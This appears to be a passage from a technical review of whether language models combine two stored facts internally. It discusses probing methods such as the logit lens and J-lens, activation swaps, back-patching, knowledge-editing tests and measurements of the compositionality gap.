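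They also report strong evidence of two-hop reasoning for up to 23% of question types (12 of 52), a result from the 70B model with the head entity swapped. The 7B model had 7 such types and the 13B model had 3. With the relation swapped, the 7B, 13B and 70B models had 3, 3 and 9. The paper's introduction describes these types as showing the pathway in more than 80% of cases, but the counts use a threshold of 64%, the joint rate if each hop independently succeeds 80% of the time. One type, which asks for the national anthem of a country described by its capital, passed for every model and both swaps, with joint rates from 0.66 to 0.82. Countries were also the intermediate entities that models handled best in SOCRATES.

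### What a positive derivative leaves open

The derivative's sign gives a direction but no size. A push of size $\alpha$ changes recall by about $\alpha\,|\nabla R|^2$ and consistency by about $\alpha\,\nabla C\cdot\nabla R$, so the change in consistency per unit of recall is

$$\frac{\nabla C\cdot\nabla R}{|\nabla R|^2}.$$

If this ratio is 0.5, one more unit of recall adds about half a unit of consistency. If it is 0.0001, recall makes almost no difference. The test counts both as successes. Reporting the ratio takes no extra runs of the model, since the test already calculates both gradients.

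Consistency can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the singer. The score depends partly on the model's confidence, so a push that sharpens an answer drawn from a memorised link may raise the score. Taking the derivative of the average divergence separately would show whether the push makes the two distributions more alike. A second control would push towards the name of an unrelated singer. If this raised consistency just as often, the effect would not be specific to Stevie Wonder. The model with random parameters can't serve as this control, because it has no memorised answers to sharpen.

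The derivative may be positive even without a second step. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained a one-layer model on single facts and on examples that mapped each intermediate entity to itself. The model then answered two-hop questions it had never seen, although it had no later layer in which to look up a second fact. Training had made each head entity raise the scores of both the intermediate entity and the final answer. In a model like this, the output vectors for the two names may well overlap, so a push towards one would also raise the other's score.

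Lin and colleagues found a similar association in pretrained models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts from TwoHopFact and then left the first relation out of the prompt, making it in effect a question about the city where a novel "was born". The correct answer became clearly more likely on items where the model could answer the full two-hop question, and only slightly more likely where it couldn't. They take this as evidence of a direct association between the head entity and the answer. But a model might also process the prompt as a question about the author and take both steps, so the result doesn't show whether it uses a direct association.

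Choosing the best layer also inflates the results, especially when there are few prompts. For all 45,595 pairs, the standard error is about 0.002, so picking the best of 31 layers could not turn a rate of 0.5 into 0.64. For a type with only 31 pairs and no real effect, the highest rate among 31 independent layers would average about 0.68. The actual inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, and a rate above 0.8 would be very unlikely by chance. A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the layer using half of the prompts and reporting the result for the other half.

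The location of the best layer is more troubling. In the 7B model it is layer 30, which leaves only one layer in which the rest of the prompt can draw on the changed state and find the mother's name. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested when information from the end of the description stops mattering to later tokens in Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers. When Shi blocked those tokens from taking in this information from layer 18 onward, the model still gave 95% of the answers it had previously got right. LLaMA-2 may differ, and a small change to the state could change the consistency score without changing any answers. Still, if this were the main route through the intermediate entity, one would expect the peak to come earlier than layer 30.

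The layer where recall peaks is also a poor guide to when the model identifies the entity. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied hidden states into a different prompt and had the model describe their content. When they used the state at the last token of the head entity, the intermediate entity first appeared at about layer 5 on average, on two-hop questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly. Outputs from such early layers are noisy, but layer 5 is much earlier than Yang and colleagues' peaks at layers 20 and 31. The logit lens may detect the entity only once the hidden state has begun to make its name a more likely output.

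Yang and colleagues argue that their results might be a lower bound on the models' ability. They tested one pathway at one layer at a time, whereas a model might spread the two steps over several layers and tokens, or retrieve the same fact in different ways. A failure on their test therefore doesn't prove that a model doesn't reason. But the successes aren't a strict lower bound, because sharpening and direct associations can produce them without using the intermediate entity.

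### Training a model to raise recall

Later researchers have reused the scores more readily than the intervention. Wang and colleagues applied both scores to Llama3-8B and two Qwen2.5 models when studying quantisation, but they compared compressed models with the originals instead of altering hidden states. Quantisation reduced first-hop accuracy by as much as 30% and second-hop accuracy by about 4% on average. Losses on composed prompts closely followed the models' ability to name the intermediate entity, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This fits the idea that the composed answer depends on the first hop, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because compression may also damage memorised links from the same head entities.

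Two studies trained models to raise recall. In one, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about married couples and their birthplaces, with an additional training objective applied at the end of the description. They used single-token names, so the objective amounted to raising the entity recall score at one layer. Recall became nearly perfect on the training prompts, but accuracy on new two-hop questions without written steps stayed at chance.

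This is weaker evidence against the recall hypothesis than it appears, because recall did not improve on the new questions either. The model learned to identify particular people in its training prompts, but not others. Balesni and colleagues also note that their objective rewarded the model for representing the intermediate entity but not for using it to find the next fact. They suspect that a representation suited to outputting a name may not work as the input to another lookup.

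Shi tested this idea more directly by teaching models a new fact and asking a two-hop question that depended on it. For example, after learning that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya was a citizen of Latvia, a model had to name the official language of her country. With plain fine-tuning, the model answered "Latvia". It had learned to say the country's name but did not use it to find the language.

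Shi then compared two extra training objectives, both applied at the end of the description. One raised the logit-lens probability of the new entity's name, much as Balesni and colleagues had done. The other made the hidden state resemble the model's hidden state when it reads the name in a neutral sentence such as "This is about Latvia". The table shows accuracy on 213 two-hop questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
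|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Raising the name's logit-lens probability | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Matching the state for reading the name | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Giving the logit-lens objective more or less weight made little difference. The objective helped somewhat on Balesni and colleagues' questions that combine an invented fact with a real one, raising accuracy from 0.11 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.17 to 0.22 for Llama-3. Matching the reading state raised accuracy to 0.41 and 0.49. On the 213 questions, Shi also trained the state to match the name's output vector, and accuracy fell to 0.22 or 0.23, below plain fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues' gradient also moves the state towards an output vector, but by a tiny amount and without retraining the model.

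These experiments concern facts that the models learned through fine-tuning, but Shi found a similar gap for facts from pretraining. On 1,302 facts about authors that Qwen2.5-7B knew, the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens 78% of the time at the end of a prompt such as "*Ubik* was written by". At the end of the description in "The person who wrote *Ubik* died in", the figure was at most 0.1% in any layer from 8 to 26. Yet the model answered 27% of 758 such questions correctly. Some of those answers may be memorised or guessed, but the lens is plainly a poor detector of whatever the model represents at that point. Yang and colleagues' first-hop test can still register a success in such cases, because it compares two scores however low both are. For example, a rise in the author's rank from 5,000th to 2,000th would normally count as a success.

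This suggests a different direction for the push. Instead of following the gradient of the entity recall score, a researcher could move the state towards the one the model has when it reads the name. If $r$ is the state at the end of "This is about Stevie Wonder", taken from the same layer, the derivative becomes

$$\nabla C(x)\cdot(r - x).$$

A positive value would mean that the two answers move closer together when the model's representation of the description becomes more like its representation of the singer's name. The test would still need to measure the size of the effect and include a control with another singer's name, but the push would no longer depend on how strongly the state promotes "Stevie" as the output.

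## Checking whether the intermediate entity is present and changes the answer

The gradient test shifts a hidden state slightly towards the singer's name and records whether agreement rises. Two more direct checks are to search the model's hidden states for the singer while it answers the composed prompt, and then to replace his representation with another singer's to see whether the answer changes to match. Researchers sometimes only search because it is easier, but a search alone can't show how the model got its answer.

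### Correct answers with no visible intermediate entity

Khandelwal and Pavlick (October 2025) searched for the intermediate answer in 18 two-step tasks. Some tasks chain two facts, such as a film's director and the director's birth year. Others change a word to its opposite and then translate that into Spanish, or add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt gives ten inputs with their answers and then a new input, with no description of the task. After *Cape Fear*, for example, the model has to infer that it should give 1942, the birth year of the film's director, Martin Scorsese.

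They studied Llama 3 3B on items for which it answered both single steps and the composed question correctly, so every item is a match as defined earlier. Twelve of the tasks had at least ten such items. For each layer, they applied the logit lens to every token from the new input to the end of the prompt and recorded the intermediate answer's best reciprocal rank across those tokens. The reciprocal rank is 1 if the answer's first token ranks first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth.

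When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", the English word "authentic" rose to a high rank in the middle layers before the Spanish word replaced it. Nearly every item in that task followed this pattern. In the film task, almost no item showed a sign of the director before the birth year appeared. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this second pattern a direct mechanism, a computation from the head entity to the answer with no detectable representation of the intermediate entity. Few items fell between the two patterns, since the intermediate entity's peak reciprocal rank was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for 82% of items across all tasks.

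The presence of the intermediate answer only weakly predicted the model's accuracy. Across twelve tasks, the two had an r² of 0.22, so a straight line relating them would account for 22% of the variation in accuracy. With so few tasks, an r² below about 0.33 could easily arise by chance. The intermediate answer also showed up clearly on many items that the model got wrong. It looked weaker on wrong answers when all the tasks were pooled, but the researchers attributed this mostly to the right and wrong answers coming from different mixes of tasks.

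The presence of the intermediate answer was more strongly related to the geometry of the task. A model turns each input token into a vector, its embedding, and has another vector for each token it can output. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector to the embedding of every input in a task would give the output vector of the right answer. They fitted this vector on 100 examples per task and measured how well it worked on the rest. The better it worked, the less often the intermediate answer appeared, with an r² of 0.65. In four other Llama and OLMo models, r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75.

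They interpret this to mean that a model computes a composed relation directly when training has given the relation a simple enough form, and otherwise goes through the two steps. That is plausible, but part of the correlation may arise because years probably have similar output vectors. A fixed vector that leads from any film title to the general area of years would then fit the film task well without pointing to the right year. The model named the exact year on these items, so it must have relied on something more precise than that vector.

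The results may also depend on the use of bare prompts. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out phrases like "the director of" because they might encourage the model to take two steps. A composed prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" includes phrases of this kind, so direct mechanisms may be less common there than in their tasks.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

The logit lens detects an entity only if the hidden state already encodes the entity's name as a likely output. A state can carry the singer's identity in another form and still let later layers find his mother. Shi's training experiments support this. Raising the name's logit-lens probability did not help models take the second step, but matching the hidden state to the one the model forms when it reads the name did.

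Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore repeated their search with a second method, which copies a hidden state into another prompt and uses the remaining layers to turn it into a word. The patterns were similar, but the r² between the intermediate entity's presence and geometry fell from 0.65 to 0.30, so whether an item counts as direct depends partly on the search method.

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, makes the point more sharply. It comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe it as a correction to the logit lens. The logit lens treats a state from layer 10 as if it used the same coordinates as the last layer. The J-lens first multiplies the state by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer:

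$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ and token $t$, and the average is over the tokens of about a thousand ordinary texts. Because the average includes effects on later tokens $t'$, the lens picks up words that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not only as the next word. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

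Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". For the 25 U.S. prompts that the model answered correctly, they recorded the first layer where the state appeared among the lens's top five words at the city token. The median was layer 7 with the J-lens and layer 22 with the logit lens. Their later experiments showed that the model no longer used the city token by layer 25. A researcher with only the logit lens could easily have concluded that the model found the capital without first identifying Texas.

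The J-lens can also miss information that is present. In a separate test, Zahedi and colleagues asked the same model for the opposites of words and looked for each word at its own token. At layer 4, the lens ranked the word only about 200th. The word was certainly present, because it was the input, and replacing the whole hidden state with the state for another word changed the answer 80% of the time. The lens did worse on words with many meanings, probably because it averages over contexts. It did much better on names, ranking a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 on.

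This suggests testing any search method on the one-hop prompt, at the end of Stevie Wonder's name, before using it to look for him in the composed prompt. If the method can't detect a representation of him where the prompt names him, its failure to detect one where the prompt only describes him is very weak evidence that the model isn't representing him.

Names of more than one token need extra care because both lenses score one token at a time, and "Stevie" alone could also mean Stevie Nicks. Huang and Wang (*Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, 2026) adapted the J-lens to models that take images as well as text, and represented each concept by a set of tokens instead of a single name. When they changed a concept inside the model, larger sets generally produced stronger effects.

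### Countries and years in SOCRATES

The SOCRATES study found a difference of this kind between types of question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that has a model express one of its own hidden states in words. They ran Mistral 7B on composed prompts for which it could recall both single facts, and saved the hidden state at the end of the description, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". They then ran the model on a second prompt, a list of names, each followed by a short description that repeats the name. The list ends with the placeholder "x", and they replaced the hidden state at "x" with the saved one. If that state represents 1984, the model should continue the list with "1984".

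The experiment covered every combination of source and target layers, with three continuations sampled for each. A combination counted as a success if any of its three continuations contained the intermediate entity. Countries appeared more often than years. Models also combined facts far more successfully when the intermediate entity was a country, which fits the idea that models answer better when they represent that entity clearly.

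But the method may simply suit countries better. A list of names with descriptions is a natural place for Japan and an odd one for 1984. There are also fewer countries than years that a model might plausibly write, so three attempts are more likely to hit the right country by luck. (The researchers did remove Syria from the standard version of the list, so that it would not prompt the model to write countries.)

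Yang, Kassner and colleagues treat the success rate as a lower bound on how often the model represents the entity, because the entity has to be clear enough to decode from a single state. The bound isn't strict, because the second run still has layers left after the copy, and these might compute the year from a state that contained only the description, even if the first run never did.

### Why a successful search does not prove use

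An entity can also be readable in a hidden state without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages that never named their own language. For a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or check whether the passage switched languages. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states across the question.

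The model now identified the language as French, and its example of an author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence placed in the middle. Over eight passages, the language and author answers followed the replacement on nearly every trial, while the results of the other two tasks hardly changed. The model must have had information about the language for all four tasks, but it used the readable representation for only some of them.

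When Gemma answers a composed prompt about Dallas, "Texas" becomes readable at the city's token and, from layer 23, at the last token of the prompt. To test which position affects the answer, Zahedi and colleagues copied in hidden states from the same question about Oakland. Copying the state at the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying the state at the last token changed it only in later layers.

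By itself, that shows when information moves from the city to the end of the prompt, but not whether the model uses the "Texas" that is readable there. So Zahedi and colleagues also replaced only the state's name at the end, and the model gave the new state's capital for at most 8% of U.S. pairs. On the Dallas prompt, it produced "California" instead of "Sacramento". They conclude that the model doesn't use this second copy of "Texas" to find the capital.

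That may be right, but a failed replacement is weaker evidence than a successful one. Their experiments show that J-lens directions work well for changing what later tokens read from a state, but they work badly for changing the last token's output, except near the top of the network. An edit at the last token might also fail for this reason.

### Replacing the intermediate entity

The stronger test is to predict the new answer before making the replacement. If the model uses Stevie Wonder as the intermediate entity, replacing him with Michael Jackson should change the answer from "Lula" to "Katherine". A drop in the probability of "Lula" would not be enough, because almost any damage to the hidden state might cause it.

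Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the best-known example, the Dallas prompt, in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They built a replacement model that imitates the original but computes with about 30 million features, each active on a recognisable kind of text. They used it to trace which features contributed to the answer "Austin", then grouped the related ones by hand, and one of the groups was about Texas.

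They then returned to the real model, suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group, which they had found by tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The answer changed to "Sacramento". Groups for other places also worked, though those for places that weren't U.S. states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

This is good evidence that the model can reach the capital through the state, but it is a case study. Lindsey and colleagues don't give a success rate over many two-hop prompts, and they say their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that shortcut reasoning ran alongside the two steps, and the swap doesn't show how much each route contributed to "Austin". The experimenter chooses how strongly to suppress one group of features and activate another, and a strong enough push towards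 California could override a shortcut that normally contributes much to the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a more systematic version in 2026. The J-lens gives each word a direction, and a hidden state contains some amount of each. Their swap exchanges the amounts for two words and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" with "ant" at every token changed the answer from 8 to 6. They tested 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the intermediate entity with a random one of the same type. The expected new answer became the model's first choice 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

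The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would supply the answer directly. To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate words with swapping the answers at different depths. In successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network. If it had worked by supplying the answer, the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

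The swaps that failed are harder to interpret. In related tests, where the prompt named a country, month, animal or number and asked for a fact about it, a swap changed the answer as expected on 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the J-lens, and the success rate was lowest for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The same doubt would apply to a failed swap on a SOCRATES question whose intermediate entity is a year.

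Zahedi and colleagues obtained higher rates with Gemma. Their swap removes the old word's direction $d_o$ from the hidden state $x$ and adds the new word's direction $d_n$:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,|x\cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

The number $s$ sets the strength of the edit. They used $s = 4$, so the edited state contained four times as much of California as it had contained of Texas. Editing at the city token changed the answer to the new state's capital for 92% of 40 U.S. pairs, and to the new country's capital for 98% of the pairs of cities elsewhere. Swapping the city instead, such as Dallas for Oakland, worked for only 65% of the U.S. pairs and 85% of the others, which suggests that the model uses the state or country at that token more than the city. Random edits never produced the new capital.

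For cities outside the United States, the capital became readable at the last token in the same layer as the country, or an earlier one, in 77% of cases. This is what we would expect if the model had memorised the link between city and capital, yet the swap worked almost every time. The model may have had both routes, but a researcher who looked only at the order in which the words became readable would have missed the one through the country.

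All of these rates are for favourable cases. Gurnee and colleagues first confirmed that the intermediate word was readable. Zahedi and colleagues kept only correct answers and single-token names, and reported the rate at the best layer. None of these rates estimates how often a model uses the intermediate entity on ordinary composed prompts.

### Making a swap easier to interpret

A hidden state copied from "the singer of 'Thriller'" may contain information about the song as well as the singer. Swapping only the direction that represents the singer reduces this risk, as does copying the hidden state from a sentence that names Michael Jackson but no song.

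Copying a whole hidden state may copy the answer along with the intermediate entity. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the word "mother" comes before the description of the singer, so the model may already have found the answer, Lula, by the end of the description. In "The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of", the description comes before the question, so the hidden state at the end of the description cannot depend on the question. Prompts in this order are therefore better for copying whole states. The state may still favour facts that people often mention about the author, such as a birthplace, but it can't contain an answer selected for this question.

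Khandelwal and Pavlick dealt with the same problem by copying states between tasks that share only their first step. They took a state from a run in which the model translated the opposite of one word into German, and put it into a run in which the model translated the opposite of another word into Spanish. On their measure of how strongly the model predicts each word, the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95. The Spanish word for the copied opposite rose by 0.20, although the German task did not require that word. This is evidence that the copied state contained the opposite itself and that the model used it. The German answer rose by 0.24, so the state also carried over part of the German task. Copying generally had less effect on items where the intermediate answer was not readable, which supports their division into two mechanisms.

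The swap must also come early enough. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tests a model that works through a series of hidden states instead of written steps. The experiment copied states between paired problems that ended with the same input but had different intermediate values. Copying at the start of the series changed the answer to match the problem the states came from in 90% of cases, but by the fifth step this happened in only 0.5%. Someone who tested only the late steps would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the intermediate value.

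Finally, it helps to remove the old entity without adding a new one, which means setting $s$ to zero in Zahedi and colleagues' formula. A successful swap shows that the model can find the answer from the new entity, but not that it needed the old one. If the model still answers "Austin" after the experimenter removes Texas, some other route to the answer was probably sufficient, provided the removal was complete.

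### Changing the fact about the singer

Swaps require access to the model's hidden states and a good way of representing the entity. Knowledge editing avoids the second requirement by changing a fact the model has stored. Suppose an edit changes the stored singer of "Superstition" to Michael Jackson. If the model uses the singer to answer the composed prompt, its answer should change to "Katherine", while its answers about the mothers of Wonder and Jackson should stay the same.

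Two benchmarks from 2023, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, made this a standard test. Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE, a set of questions whose answers should change after an edit to one or more facts. They found that edited models often recalled the new fact but failed the questions that depended on it.

The choice of which fact to edit matters a great deal when testing whether a model combines facts. If the edit changes Stevie Wonder's mother, the new answer to the composed prompt is the name that the edit trained the model to say, and the model might produce that name for almost any question that mentions a mother. If the edit changes the singer instead, the correct new answer, "Katherine", appears nowhere in the edit.

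Many benchmark questions are less useful because the newly written fact contains the final answer. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) counts 1,852 such cases in the MQuAKE-CF-3K dataset. In Shi's MQuAKE test set for Qwen2.5, 241 of the 300 two-hop cases were of this kind. Plain fine-tuning got between 81% and 89% of these questions right, compared with about 30% of those where the answer was not in the edit. RippleEdits separates the two kinds, and only its first category, Compositionality I, consists entirely of questions whose answer is not in the edit.

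He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, show how a well-learned edit can still fail. They edited GPT-J, a model from 2021, with ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one layer so that the model links a subject with a new fact. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on 240 MQuAKE questions after they edited the first of the two facts.

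| Layer edited | Edited fact, reworded | Second fact | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 90.8% | 22.5% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 90.4% | 14.2% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 91.2% | 3.3% |

After the edit at layer 5, the model lacked one fact for at most 7.5% of the questions and the other for at most 9.2%, so it must have known both for at least 83.3%. Yet it combined them for only 28.3%. The layer 20 result is weaker evidence about combining facts, because the edit mostly failed to carry over to a new wording. He and colleagues also think that a late edit can come after the second step needs it.

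Writing the same fact into several layers improved results, mainly for edits to the second fact, where accuracy rose from 3.9% with layer 5 alone to 39.8% with six layers. But the model's accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%. He and colleagues found that edited models tended to give the new answer whatever the question was, so some of these successes may be accidental.

### Why a failed edit is ambiguous

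If the model still answers "Lula" after an edit that credits "Superstition" to Michael Jackson, it may have memorised a link from the song to "Lula" and never used the singer. Alternatively, the edit may have made the model name Jackson as the singer without changing whatever the second step draws on.

Shi's experiments favour this second explanation, at least for fine-tuning. After an edit, the three models recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, so missing facts can't explain most of their failures on two-hop questions. Their accuracy on those questions was about 30%, which should be compared with the 51% to 55% that the same models scored on the corresponding questions with their original facts.

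Shi then replaced a single hidden state in the edited models, in a middle layer at the end of the description, with the original model's state from reading the new entity's name. On the sentence-completion versions of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54% or 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second step still worked after editing, but the edit had not given it the right input.

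The reverse swap also worked. Models that Shi trained to match the state for reading the new name answered 51% to 53% of the questions correctly, but accuracy fell to between 12% and 31% when Shi put the old entity back. Together, the two swaps are stronger evidence that these models use the intermediate entity than the edit or a search of the hidden states alone.

When models edited by fine-tuning or by a rival method answered these questions incorrectly, they gave the new intermediate entity itself 25% to 56% of the time. In the Superstition example, this would mean answering "Michael Jackson" when asked for the mother.

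| Answer after the edit | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Katherine | The composed prompt drew on the new singer |
| Lula | The model has a separate link from the song to Lula, or the edit did not reach the state that the second step reads |
| Michael Jackson | The model recalled the new fact but did not take the second step |

A researcher can tell the two explanations for "Lula" apart by inserting Jackson's representation by hand, as Shi did. If the answer becomes "Katherine", the edit was at fault. It also helps to check beforehand that the model knows who Jackson's mother is and can answer composed prompts about songs he really recorded.

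A successful edit also needs checking, because it may have inserted the answer near the end of the computation. *ACE* (2025), which introduces an editing method for multi-hop questions, tests for this by turning off the part of the edit that supplies the final value. The activations for the intermediate entities stayed about the same, but the activation at the answer fell by over 40%. The paper overstates this result by treating it as definitive evidence that the new fact passes through the intermediate entities. If those activations come before the part that was turned off, they could not have changed, and we would also expect the activation at the answer to fall if the edit supplied the answer late. Replacing the intermediate entity in the edited model would be a better test.

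### What each finding supports when the answers match

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediate entity is readable while the model processes the composed prompt | The model represents the entity at that token and layer | The answer may come from another route, with the entity playing no part |
| The intermediate entity is not readable | A direct mechanism is possible, and more likely if the same method does find the entity in the one-hop prompt | The entity may be present in another form, or at a token or layer that nobody searched |
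| Replacing the entity changes the answer to the one that fits the replacement | The model can use the entity to find the answer to this prompt | A shortcut may also contribute when nobody intervenes, and the replacement may have carried the head entity or the answer with it |

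## What disagreement does and does not show

Suppose a model completes the first-hop prompt with "Stevie Wonder" and the one-hop prompt with "Lula", but completes the composed prompt with "Katherine". It knows both facts but gets the composed question wrong. The model may have identified Wonder and then failed to look up his mother, and it may answer the same question correctly in another wording. The error therefore doesn't show that the model can't combine facts, or that it ignored what it knows about Wonder.

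### The compositionality gap

The usual measure of this failure is the compositionality gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{items with both single facts right and the composed answer wrong}}{\text{items with both single facts right}}$$

Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022. They tested GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic facts, and the gap did not shrink as the models grew. When a model answers without written steps, the gap is one minus latent composability.

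Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it again in 2025 on newer models, with 100 examples from each of four tasks. Two tasks use facts about books and national parks, and the other two involve arithmetic and translating the opposite of a word.

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
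| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons before answering | 18% |

Larger models did better here, unlike in the GPT-3 results, although Llama 3 did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could use up to 2,000 tokens to work out the answer first, so their figures do not measure latent reasoning.

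The prompts did not describe the task, so a model could also fail by inferring the wrong one. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

Like latent composability, the gap depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o's latent composability of 7.6% on SOCRATES means a gap of 92.4%, nearly twice the figure in the table. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across Khandelwal and Pavlick's 18 tasks.

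Part of the gap may come from how the prompts are worded rather than from a failure to combine facts. Suppose a model recalls each fact under 80% of wordings, independently of the other fact. The composed prompt is in effect a new wording of both facts, so even a model that always combines what it recalls would answer only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of composed prompts correctly, a gap of 36 percentage points.

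In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much unstable knowledge matters for questions about dates and the order of events. They kept a question only if the model answered each sub-question correctly and also gave consistent, correct answers to every paraphrase of each underlying fact. The paraphrase check removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question check. Yet the overall failure rate fell by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and unstable knowledge explained only a minority of the failures.

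### The intermediate entity may come too late

A transformer runs its layers once, in order. If it identifies Wonder at layer 20 but can look up facts about him only in layers 10 to 15, the lookup never happens. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late* and tested it on six LLaMA and Pythia models. They used prompts where the model knew both facts but failed the composed question, and excluded any it could answer without the head entity or without the first relation.

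Back-patching gives the model a second chance to use its own intermediate result. The experimenter runs the composed prompt and saves one token's hidden state from a later layer, then runs the same prompt again and replaces that token's state in an earlier layer with the saved one. The layers in between then process the saved state again. This adds no new information, so if the answer is now correct, the model already had what it needed.

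At least one choice of layers produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the token. LLaMA 2 13B had the lowest rate and Pythia 6.9B the highest.

These rates are hard to interpret because a prompt counts as a success if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 such pairs, and some may give the right name by luck. A useful control would count how often the same search produces one particular wrong answer, such as another singer's mother. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to improve answers, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which.

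Their direct evidence about timing is mixed. They used Patchscopes to record the layer where the intermediate entity first became readable at the end of the description. In LLaMA 3 8B, this was layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and layer 11.9 when it failed. In the other five models, the difference was much smaller relative to their depth, and in two of them the entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases. The entity was readable in 41% to 78% of failed cases, so the first step often succeeded even when the answer was wrong.

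Balesni and colleagues tried to remove the timing problem through training. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts, so the second fact should have been available after the model identified the intermediate entity. Accuracy on new composed questions stayed near chance. They also point out that if models stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so bad ordering alone should leave accuracy at around 50%. Training in stages weakened recall of the single facts, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the experiment suggests that storing facts in the right order is not enough for the model to combine them.

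### Later layers may not be able to use it

Wrong answers sometimes show which step a model failed to take. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models gave nearly all the single facts correctly but got only 11 or 12 of the two-step questions right in the first wording. They usually went wrong by naming the intermediate entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Shi's edited models often made the same mistake. This mistake suggests that a model took the first step but not the second. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that the second step is the bottleneck.

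Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, suggest why that step fails. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own, plus about 274,000 composed examples that used only 95% of the facts. The test questions combined facts in ways not found in the training data, and fell into four groups according to whether each fact had appeared in a composed example.

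| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In composed examples | In composed examples | Perfect | 100% |
| Seen only singly | In composed examples | Improved late in training | 97% |
| In composed examples | Seen only singly | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use a fact it had seen only on its own as the first hop, but not as the second. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues studied the hidden state at layer 5, where the intermediate entity was clearly readable. They replaced this state with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. In the running example, this would replace the state from "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the one from "the singer of 'Sir Duke'", another Wonder song.

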